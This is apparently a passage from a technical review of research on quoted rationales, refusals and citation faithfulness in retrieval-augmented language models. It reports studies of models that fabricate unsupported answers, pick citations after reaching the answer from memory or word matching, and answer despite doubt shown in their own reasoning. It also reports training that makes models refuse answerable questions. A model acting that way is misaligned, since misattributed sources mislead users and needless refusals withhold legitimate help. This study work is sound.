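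Fang and colleagues say that without the penalty, the model copies more of everything. Their measurements suggest that the length of its reasoning matters at least as much. On Ruler, a test of finding items in long texts, adding the evidence reward raised the 35-billion-parameter model's overlap with its input only from 35.7% to 36.6%, but doubled its reasoning from about 2,800 to 5,700 tokens. GEAR cut the overlap to 27.0% and the reasoning to about 2,100 tokens. Since copying and length changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the gain.

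A model can also stop copying and still fail. In one Ruler task, the model has to find the three most common words in a long list of nonsense words. The untrained model copied the list until it ran out of tokens. The model trained on correct answers alone copied almost nothing but got stuck repeating one word. The model trained with GEAR gave the right answer after 2,920 tokens.

### Rewards for useful quotations

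Two other methods reward quotations in the reasoning, with reported gains in accuracy. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a format close to RAFT's. The model analyzes the question, quotes evidence verbatim, reasons from it and then answers. A second model compares the evidence from all the attempts at a question and rates each attempt's evidence from 1 to 5 for usefulness. The correctness of the answer makes up 60% of the reward, the evidence rating 30% and the format 10%.

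The average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on eight benchmarks rose from 58.0 to 63.1 with this method, and to 59.2 with GRPO that rewarded only correct answers. Two other Qwen3 models scored 1.2 and 2.5 points higher with the method than with GRPO. Every few steps, Guan and colleagues also retrained the rating model on cases in which it had given a high rating and the answer was correct, or a low rating and the answer was wrong. This keeps the rating model from rewarding evidence that merely looks relevant, although a right answer reached by luck would still count in the evidence's favor.

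Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, don't need a rating model. They use a fixed 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to measure how surprising each quotation s is, first by itself and then after the question x and the document c. If L is the average surprise per token, the reward for a quotation is

r = 1 − L(s | x, c) / L(s).

If the surprise falls from 3.0 to 0.3, the quotation earns a reward of 0.9. An invented quotation would earn much less, because the document wouldn't make its words more predictable. But an exact copy of a distractor would probably earn nearly as much as a copy of the evidence. So the separate reward for a correct answer must provide most of the incentive to choose relevant text.

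On LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, this method scored 36.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Training on correct answers alone gave 32.8% and 30.4%. The benchmark has only about 500 questions, so the individual gains are uncertain, but Yu and colleagues also report higher averages on two other benchmarks.

These gains seem to contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that rewarding overlap with the evidence does harm. The results probably differ because the rewards measure different things. GEAR's evidence term grows with the share of the reasoning that is copied. Yu and colleagues average the reward over the quotations, so a second quotation as good as the first adds nothing, and Guan and colleagues rate usefulness. Neither method gives a model much reason to copy more than it needs.

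### Does more copying mean less fabrication?

Long and colleagues argued that models that copy more text hallucinate less, and they trained CopyPasteLLM to prefer copied answers. The later studies differ in where they look for copied text, how they select it and what they measure.

| Study | Where the copied text is | What the method favors | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Final answer | Copied text with the correct answer attached | Choosing the passage's answer |
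| Pham and colleagues | Final answer | Supported sentences that are not copied | Support for self-written sentences |
| Fang and colleagues | Reasoning | Copying evidence but not distractors | Accuracy |
| Guan and colleagues | Reasoning | Quotations rated as useful | Accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues | Reasoning | Quotations that the document makes predictable | Accuracy |

Long and colleagues agree with Pham and colleagues that copied sentences in final answers are less often unsupported. The human labels on 131,087 sentences are much better evidence for this than the original comparison of six models.

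They do conflict over what a high copy share shows. Long and colleagues take it as direct evidence of faithfulness. The Qwen3.5-9B experiment shows that a model can nearly double its copy share while becoming much less useful, so copy share can't be used to measure answer quality once training rewards it, even indirectly. CopyPasteLLM may have avoided this problem because its preferred responses had passed a relevance filter and ended with the correct answer, two safeguards that a reward for support alone lacks.

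Fang and colleagues' results conflict with this claim much less than their title suggests. The researchers measured wrong answers to arithmetic problems, not unsupported statements, and the harmful cases involved copying large parts of a long document. In the Oberoi rationale, by contrast, 15 of the 64 ten-word stretches (23%) lie inside a quotation, counting words instead of tokens. That share is in the range where DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, and both quotations come from relevant passages.

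Rewarding the amount of copied text is therefore a poor way to train a model to write quoted rationales. A developer could instead combine parts of these methods by checking the quotations with a string match, rewarding the sentences between quotations only if the quotations support them, and adding a reward for the correct answer. None of the five studies both trained a model this way and counted the unsupported statements that remained.

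## When the passages do not contain the answer

If no passage contains the answer, a model has nothing useful to quote. It can refuse, or it can give an answer that the passages don't support, which counts as fabricated even if it is true. Whether it refuses depends heavily on the responses in its training examples where the passages also lacked the answer.

### RAFT's missing passages

RAFT includes training questions whose passages lack the answer, but it does so to make the model memorize answers, not to teach it to refuse. Zhang and colleagues keep the supporting passage for a fraction P of the training questions and remove it for the rest, without changing the target output. Memorizing makes some sense here because they test each model on the documents it trained on.

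Zhang and colleagues tried different values of P, the share of training examples that include the supporting passage, on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The best value was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset, so in one case accuracy was highest when most training examples lacked the supporting passage. But every test question in this experiment came with its supporting passage and four distractors, so the experiment didn't test what the model does when the passage is missing. The researchers also didn't measure refusals.

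Suppose the builder withholds both Oberoi passages. The student's input then contains only a passage about a hotel in Jakarta and some unrelated text, but its target rationale still has "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" between quotation markers. The student could learn to copy that sentence if the passage were present, but without it, the student has to memorize the sentence or learn to write something plausible between the markers. At P = 80%, a set of 10,000 examples would include 2,000 of this kind.

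LlamaIndex's code builds its examples this way if a user lowers P. It replaces the source passage in the student's context with a random one, then has GPT-4 write the quoted reasoning from the original passage. P defaults to 100%, however, and the main routine has no option to change it. A post in the RAFT developers' code repository, *Distractor document chunk size*, quotes code for choosing distractors that matches LlamaIndex's, but it doesn't quote the line that writes the answer.

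The claim that RAFT teaches models to invent quotations is therefore an inference that nobody seems to have tested. A model might instead memorize its documents well enough to quote them correctly, which would be useful until someone revised the documents. An exact-match check would flag both invented and memorized quotations, since neither would be in the context, and software could then replace the reply with a refusal.

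Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, in *Divide-Then-Align*. They use the name RAFT for a wider family of methods that fine-tune on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. Two of their three fine-tuned models refused none of 3,000 test questions, although about a third could not be answered from either the passages or the model's memory. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning, but the original Llama-2 models never refused either. The result therefore shows that this kind of training doesn't teach models to refuse, but not that it stops them from refusing.

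### Facts the model doesn't know

Research on fine-tuning without documents suggests that training on examples with missing passages may encourage hallucination. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that matched what it already knew, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. If a model has no knowledge of the Oberoi Group, a RAFT example about it without the passage is much like one of these new facts.

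*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two related findings. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it tends to imitate the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those responses were confident rationales with quotations, the model will presumably write more of them. Newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts, so a student model that has memorized "Delhi" as the answer for one hotel company might give it for another. It is unclear how strongly either effect carries over to models that are given documents.

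A builder could also use the imitation effect by keeping the missing-passage examples and changing their targets to refusals. HotpotQA suits this because most of its questions need two passages, and the builder can remove just one. If only the passage about the family is left, the target could quote the sentence that connects the family to the Oberoi Group, then state that no passage gives the group's head office. OCC-RAG's refusal examples also keep part of the evidence.

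### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even after a model has learned to refuse, developers who choose between versions by accuracy will tend to favor those that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that when a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, refusing is never the best strategy. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and a refusal earns zero. They note that this also applies to models with retrieved documents. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

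They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then scores, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the deduction is nine points, and the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average.

For grounded question answering, this rule's deduction has to apply to every answer the passages don't support, even if the answer is true. Otherwise, a model that is 95% sure of an answer from memory would still give it, whatever the passages contained.

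### Refusing more and answering less

A model can lower its fabrication rate just by refusing more questions. Suppose a hypothetical test has 60 questions that the passages answer and 40 that they don't, and every wrong or unsupported answer counts as fabricated.

| Model | Correct, of 60 answerable | Wrong, of 60 answerable | Answered, of 40 unanswerable | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
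| Answers everything | 48 | 12 | 40 | 52% |
| Refuses half at random | 24 | 6 | 20 | 26% |
| Refuses mainly when evidence is missing | 45 | 9 | 17 | 26% |

Both models that refuse halve the fabrication rate, but one of them refuses at random, with no ability to judge the passages. The random refuser gets 40% of answerable questions right and still answers 50% of unanswerable ones, while the other model gets 75% right and answers 43% of unanswerable ones. Random refusal lowers both shares by the same factor, whereas better judgment mostly lowers the share of unanswerable questions answered.

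The same trade-off appears in real training runs. Sun and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer without passages and whether the passages contained it. They then used preference optimization, along with supervised fine-tuning, to teach the model to refuse only when it didn't know the answer and the passages didn't contain it. For those questions, they included even the correct answer among the rejected responses to avoid encouraging guessing. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for 3,000 questions, about 1,970 of which the model should have been able to answer.

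| Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on mixed passages | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 1,390 | 1,610 | 0 |
| Full method | 1,260 | 660 | 1,080 |
| Full method without preference optimization | 770 | 360 | 1,870 |

Without preference optimization, the model gave far fewer wrong answers, and 67.8% of its answers were correct, compared with 65.5% for the full method. But it correctly answered only 38.8% of the questions it should have been able to answer, compared with 63.7% for the full method, and more than half of its refusals were unnecessary.

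### Separate rewards for answering, citing and refusing

Reinforcement learning can score refusals directly. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models to give correct answers with citation markers and to refuse when the documents were insufficient. The models did not write marked quotations, so the study covers refusal and reasoning but not quoting.

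Training had two stages. Stage 1 used 300 answerable questions and rewarded correct statements and good citations. Stage 2 used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and added a reward for the decision to answer or refuse. Leaving out the points for correct formatting, a reply with one statement earns the following in stage 2:

| Reply | Documents contain the answer | Documents lack the answer |
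|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a good citation | 1.5 | – |
| Correct, with a bad citation | 0.5 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | Up to 1 |

Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this scheme sometimes makes refusing the better choice. Let u be the chance that the documents lack the answer. A model that would otherwise answer correctly and cite well scores an average of 1.5(1 − u) by answering and about u by refusing, so refusing is better once u exceeds 0.6. For a model that would get the answer wrong anyway, refusing is better once u exceeds 1/3.

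Sim and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, and ordinary and reasoning versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their overall score is the average of answer correctness, citation quality and a refusal score. The refusal score is the average of how well a model refuses unanswerable questions and how well it recognizes answerable ones. Before training, the reasoning variant had the higher overall score in eight of nine comparisons. Reasoning made the largest difference to the refusal score, raising it by an average of 13.1% before training and 20.4% after. Training raised the overall score by 11.5 points for reasoning variants and 7.0 points for the others.

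Those averages don't show how many answerable questions the models refused, but the published refusal scores and answer rates are enough to calculate this for ExpertQA, which was not part of the training data. About 31% of its questions were answerable from the documents. The table gives the calculated shares of questions that Qwen3-8B attempted, whether or not it answered them correctly.

| Qwen3-8B on ExpertQA | Attempted, of answerable | Attempted, of unanswerable |
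|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, untrained | 100% | 98% |
| Reasoning off, both stages | 57% | 16% |
| Reasoning on, untrained | 94% | 78% |
| Reasoning on, stage 1 only | 100% | 99% |
| Reasoning on, stage 2 only | 93% | 75% |
| Reasoning on, both stages | 73% | 43% |

Reasoning alone made the untrained model somewhat more willing to refuse. Stage 1, which used only 300 questions, all of them answerable, then removed almost all of its refusals. RAFT may carry the same risk, because its training targets never refuse. Both stages together cut attempts at unanswerable questions to 43%, but the model also stopped attempting about a quarter of the answerable ones. With reasoning off, the trained model refused even more and had a higher overall score (60.9 compared with 52.6), but its score for answer correctness was ten points lower.

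The refusal reward failed for the ordinary Llama model, which answered only 1% to 4% of questions on the three main datasets before training and all of them afterward. Stage 1 may have eliminated its refusals, leaving GRPO with none to reinforce in stage 2. Without the deduction for bad citations, both Qwen models answered nearly every question.

The same Llama model learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples based on GPT-4's outputs, but preference optimization then made it refuse too often. After fine-tuning, it attempted roughly 46% of the answerable questions in ELI5 and 15% of the unanswerable ones. After preference optimization, those figures fell to 15% and 2%. Its overall score still rose from 44.1 to 47.9 because its citations improved.

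### Reasoning models that answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack a necessary detail. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

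Two reasoning models, a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were fine-tuned from, and often invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of math problems.

Differences in training probably explain part of the conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers push models toward definite replies. In Llama models saved at successive stages of training, abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Sim and colleagues rewarded refusals as well, but their reasoning models were better at refusing even before that training, so there must be other causes.

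The models had different starting points. The ordinary Qwen3 models almost never refused, which left reasoning plenty of room to help, whereas s1.1 was built on a model that was among the best at abstaining in AbstentionBench. The tasks also differ. A model can search a set of documents and notice that none has the answer, but it has nothing to search when a math problem is missing a number. Savkin and colleagues' tests fit this account, because switching on Qwen3's reasoning also improved its refusals when it had passages to check. Instructions matter too, since a system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model in AbstentionBench. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

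A model can also notice the problem and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. Sim and colleagues saw the reverse error. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one of their models identified Josef Bican, with 805 goals, in its reasoning, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer.

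They tried to fix this with an extra reward for reasoning that supports the final decision. Agreement between the reasoning and the decision rose by 8% on average, while the overall score fell by 1.2%. A quoted rationale could have the same fault, since a model might quote the sentence about the Oberoi family, note that it names no city, and still answer "Delhi". An exact-match check would pass that reply, so a checker would also have to compare the reasoning with the decision to answer.

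## Tests of whether the model used the passage it cites

A support checker can confirm that a passage supports a statement, but not that the model got the statement from that passage. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a passage that gives the answer. The model might take "Berlin" from the passage, or remember it from training and then look for a passage to cite. Both routes lead to the same reply and citation, so nobody can tell which one the model took by reading the reply. The only way to find out is to change the input or the inside of the model and see how the reply changes.

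*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2025) uses this example to separate two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also had a causal influence on the claim. This is stricter than faithfulness to context, which an answer the model recalled from memory can satisfy.

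Their definition suggests two tests. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or turn to other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text and the model's answer stays the same, it should still cite the same passages. Wallat and colleagues ran only the second test, because they thought the first would require a better understanding of the model's internal process.

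### Planting words in another passage

Researchers tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give grounded answers with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, usually about four tokens long, added them to the end of other passages and asked the same questions again. In one case, Command-R+ had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, citing two passages. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address with "Carl Weathers" pasted at the end. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the other two.

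When the planted phrase was in a passage that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, the model cited that passage 57% of the time. The figure was 55% for passages it had cited for something else and 12% for random ones.

The paper's abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is how often the model cited the planted passage when its new answer repeated the planted phrase, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Including cases where the answer didn't repeat the phrase, the model cited the planted passage in 273 of 702 cases, or 39%.

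Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages held enough information to produce the claim. The model reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases when given only a planted passage, but it did so in only 30% to 43% even when given the passages it had originally cited. Its answers evidently vary a lot with the context, so some of the new citations might have appeared without the planted phrase.

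### The Heath Ledger example and the missing control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control for this. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is much smaller than Command-R+. Their test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation marker. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it names Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role.
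2. A program copies four consecutive words from the answer and pastes them at the end of a passage the model didn't cite. Here it pastes "Heath Ledger plays the" into passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode.
3. The model answers again. It still names Ledger, but now it cites passage 4.

Passage 1 is still in the context and still supports the answer. The pasted words stop before "Joker" and don't mention the film, so the model seems to have chosen its citation based on the wording alone.

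This doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read Ledger's name in passage 1 both times and used word matching only to choose the marker. Either way, the marker is a poor guide to where the answer came from.

The control runs the same context without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted).

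Khan and Bhuyan planted words in three kinds of passage. The table gives the results for Natural Questions (NQ).

| Where the words go | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage the model didn't cite | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| A passage swapped in from another question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| A passage the model cited for a different sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |

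The zero for the uncited passage follows from the design. Removing the four words restores the original context, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer and citation.

In the last row, the model cited the planted passage 84% of the time, but in the control, without the planted words, it cited the same passage every time. The control rate is this high because the program chose a passage the model already cited, and the count includes citations anywhere in the reply. The 84% is therefore not evidence of post-rationalization. Planting the words made a citation less likely on all four datasets, presumably because any edit to the context can change the reply.

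The control invalidates this way of counting, but not the finding that citations follow planted words. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence they had copied from, this kind of passage still had a positive effect of 11 to 20 points, although only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage, but the counting problem may not affect it because they looked for citations on the planted phrase itself.

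### Training for correct answers doesn't help

The main measure is the effect of planting words in an uncited passage. Khan and Bhuyan compared the base model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
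| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For the base model, about one citation in seven moved on NQ and HAGRID, and about one in eleven on QAMPARI. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which has longer answers and uses web pages instead of Wikipedia. A rate from one dataset therefore doesn't describe the model in general.

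None of the agents did measurably better than the base model. The only clear difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was three points worse. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since an agent that gives the right answer with the wrong marker still gets the full reward for its answer.

Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would probably have detected a difference of about seven points. That is around half the base model's rate on NQ and HAGRID, so they could have missed a smaller improvement. They also gave every model a fixed set of passages, although the agents had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of QAMPARI questions and the base model declined 37%, so the agents' rates come from a somewhat different set of questions than the base model's.

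These rates are well below those for Command-R+, but the tests differ. Command-R+ could cite several passages at once and add the planted one to the others, while the Qwen models had to give up a good citation to follow the planted words.

A moved citation could also mean that the model is following instructions, since the prompt tells it to answer only from the passages and the planted words are in the passage it cites. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but haven't checked by hand how often it applies. The explanation is weak in the Ledger case, where the fragment doesn't state the fact.

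They suggest using the test in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. The test needs no judge model, so it would take little compute.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss, who traced a Llama model's citations largely to matching names, measured how much each internal activation contributed to the decision to cite. In one of their examples, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Uganda is". In a second run, the document is a sentence of the same form about something else. After "Kampala", the model either opens a citation marker or ends the sentence. The researchers measured its preference d as the model's score for an opening bracket minus its score for a full stop.

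They then swapped activations between the two runs, a method called activation patching, and calculated

score = (d_patched − d_irrelevant) / (d_relevant − d_irrelevant).

For example, if d is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. That activation would account for half the difference in the model's preference for citing.

Replacing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citing behavior, even though the question is identical in both runs. That activation seems to record that the name also appears in the document. Activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there.

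The later stages were spread across many components. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30% of it. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this as a series of checks that must all succeed before the model cites.

Matching names was enough in this experiment, because the irrelevant documents were about other things. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would cite a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The Batman cartoon example suggests that a model might.

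Citing and answering may also be less separate than these results imply. When the researchers strengthened the same components on HotpotQA, the share of replies that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, and the share with the right answer rose from 55% to 64%. They studied only one model and didn't trace the components that produce the answer, so it is unclear how much the two sets of components overlap.

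### From markers to quotations

All of these tests use citation markers. A marker can point to any passage, but a 13-word quotation will usually match only one. A model that quotes its evidence could follow the planted words only by quoting "Heath Ledger plays the", and a reader would see that this fragment doesn't support the answer. Quotations make this kind of misattribution easier to spot, but they don't rule out post-rationalization, because a model can answer from what it learned in training and then copy a sentence from the source that contains the answer.

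*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that the quality of a model's quotations had little to do with whether its training examples contained any. The models had to decide whether a contract supports a given statement. One version of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained only on the correct verdicts, and another on reasoning that quoted the contract.

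| Training | Accuracy | Replies with only exact quotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 59.7% |
| Reasoning with quotations | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Verdicts alone | 89.6% | 72.9% |

The model trained on bare verdicts quoted at least as accurately as the one trained on quotations. Its verdict accuracy was almost the same (89.9%) when the prompt asked for no quotations, so quoting had little effect on its verdicts. This would be expected if the model writes its verdict first. Each version comes from a single training run, and the verdict-only version also trained on some hard questions that were left out of the quotation version's data.

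Hiding the cited evidence tests whether the answer depends on it. *DocTrace* (2026), a study of questions about long documents, reports that hiding the parts cited in a system's reasoning changed 82.8% of answers that had been correct, while hiding the same number of uncited parts changed 9.6%. The answers clearly depended on the document, but a model that found the answer there and added the citation afterwards would produce the same result, so the test doesn't show that writing the citation helped.

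Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, swapped the legal authority in a question, such as one article of the European Convention on Human Rights for another, and kept the facts of the case. Seven models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of replies, but their verdicts changed in only 30% to 77% of cases on two sets of court decisions. An unchanged verdict does not by itself show that a model ignored the authority, because two authorities can lead to the same verdict. In a third dataset, the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent, and at most 22% of answers changed. A careful reader could still have worked out the right answer from the surrounding text.

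### Changing the reasoning before the answer

The closest test of a quoted rationale is by Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They edited HotpotQA and MuSiQue passages to support a different answer, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and had models reason from the edited version. They then restored the original passage, kept the outdated reasoning and asked for an answer. They also ran the reverse test, with reasoning from the original passage and the edited passage shown when the model answered.

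The models answered in two setups. In the continuation setup, the outdated reasoning appeared in the model's own thinking, after the passages and right before the answer. In the separate-call setup, the model received the reasoning in a new request, with the passages last. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the current passage.

| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
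|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

A quoted rationale works like continuation, since the model writes it just before the answer. When Li and colleagues tested continuation, every model repeated the outdated conclusion in about two-thirds of cases or more, even though the correct passage was in its input. Telling Qwen3-14B to check its reasoning against the evidence made no difference, but having it reason again from the current passage raised the share of cases in which it followed the passage to 86.6%.

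When the reasoning and passages agreed, deleting the reasoning lowered HotpotQA accuracy by only 5 to 7 points in continuation, which would have given a very different impression of how much the model relies on it. A deletion test therefore can't show which source a model would follow when the two conflict.

Most of the reasoning's influence came from its last line. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only that line gave accuracy within two points of the full reasoning. In quoted rationales, the last line is usually the model's own conclusion, not a quotation. If someone changes "Delhi" to "Mumbai" in a quotation but leaves "so the head office is in Delhi" after it, the model may repeat the conclusion.

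Li and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with supporting sentences of about the same total length, copied from the passages. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on MuSiQue. Copied evidence can therefore substitute for reasoning, at least when human annotators have already chosen the right sentences.

### An experiment on models trained to quote

Nayakanti and colleagues trained one model to include quotations in its reasoning, but nobody seems to have altered such a model's quotations to see whether its answers change. A researcher could do this by combining parts of existing experiments. They would first edit the Oberoi passage so that it gives Mumbai as the head office, and check that the new text supports only "Mumbai". *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) describes this kind of editing and checking for multi-step questions, with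 usable edits for 5,169 of 7,276 examples.

The tester would change "Delhi" to "Mumbai" in the quotation right after the model finishes its last quotation, before it can state a conclusion. Editing the passage, the quotation, both or neither gives four cases.

| City in the passage | City in the quotation | Answer if it follows the quotation | Answer if it follows the passage | Answer if it follows memory |
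|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | Delhi | Delhi | Delhi | Delhi |
| Delhi | Mumbai | Mumbai | Delhi | Delhi |
| Mumbai | Delhi | Delhi | Mumbai | Delhi |
| Mumbai | Mumbai | Mumbai | Mumbai | Delhi |

Like the planting test, this experiment needs a control for the effect of editing itself. Changing "head office" to "main office" in the quotation should not change the answer, and deleting the city from both the passage and the quotation should make the model refuse to answer. *EviScope* (2026) applies the same logic to whole contexts, pairing each of 40 questions with sufficient, noisy, insufficient and conflicting evidence.

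A change in the model's confidence can also reveal a weaker influence that doesn't change the answer. *LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to depend on their reasoning, measures this as

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′),

where a is the original answer, q the question, r the original reasoning and r′ the altered version. If changing the quotation lowers the probability of "Delhi" from 0.9 to 0.3, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1. The model would still be influenced by the quotation even if "Delhi" remained its most likely answer.

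The same test should include a student trained on paraphrased evidence and the model before training. If all three models follow the altered text equally often, training on verbatim quotations hasn't made the answer depend more on the evidence. Even a strong dependence wouldn't guarantee less fabrication, because the model might quote a distractor. A few hundred questions per model would be enough to detect effects as large as the differences between continuation and separate calls, which were 30 to 61 points.

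## Human evaluations and quotations in deployed products

In 2022, DeepMind trained a model on human judgments comparing finished answers with the quoted words. Ordinary readers can only make this comparison, while researchers can also edit a passage or a quotation to see whether a model depends on it.

### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, fine-tuned Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to answer questions using pages from Google Search. The result, GopherCite, writes a short answer and then one supporting quotation. The probability of the whole reply is therefore

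P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages).

The first factor doesn't include the quotation, so quoting can't improve an answer while the model is writing it. Quoting can help afterward, when the system chooses among up to 64 candidate replies. A reward model trained on human preferences picks one based on both its answer and its quotation. Menick and colleagues say they don't try to ensure that the quotation reflects why the model gave its answer.

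After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. Software prevented the remaining errors by restricting the model, once it opened a quotation, to text that exactly matched the retrieved page.

Human raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and supported. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It is supported if the quotation alone is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both.

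| Method | Natural Questions (short facts) | ELI5 (explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first reply | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first reply | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Choosing among many replies helped more than reinforcement learning. The tests had only 115 and 121 questions, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. Reference answers from the Natural Questions dataset, shown with the paragraphs that human annotators chose as evidence, passed 83.5% of the time, so GopherCite came close to the human standard on short facts.

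Two baselines show that quoting a source exactly doesn't ensure that an answer passes. When the researchers paired each correct answer with the Wikipedia sentence most similar to the question and answer, only 51.3% of the pairs passed. Word overlap is therefore not a reliable way to find the right quotations when building training examples from verified answers. On ELI5, an untuned Gopher that had to quote exactly passed 20.7% of the time. When it answered without quoting and a program attached the most similar sentences afterward, it passed 42.1% of the time, although the program could also choose among eight answers.

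Menick and colleagues didn't train a matching model to answer without quotations, so these ratings don't show whether quoting reduced fabrication.

### Declining the doubtful questions

GopherCite always writes an answer, but the system can replace it with "I don't know" if the reward model's score is too low. When the threshold was set so that the system answered 70% of questions, more than 90% of those answers passed on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5. Those figures imply roughly the following for every 100 questions.

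| Questions | Attempted | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Natural Questions | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| ELI5 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| ELI5 | 70 | 56 | 14 |

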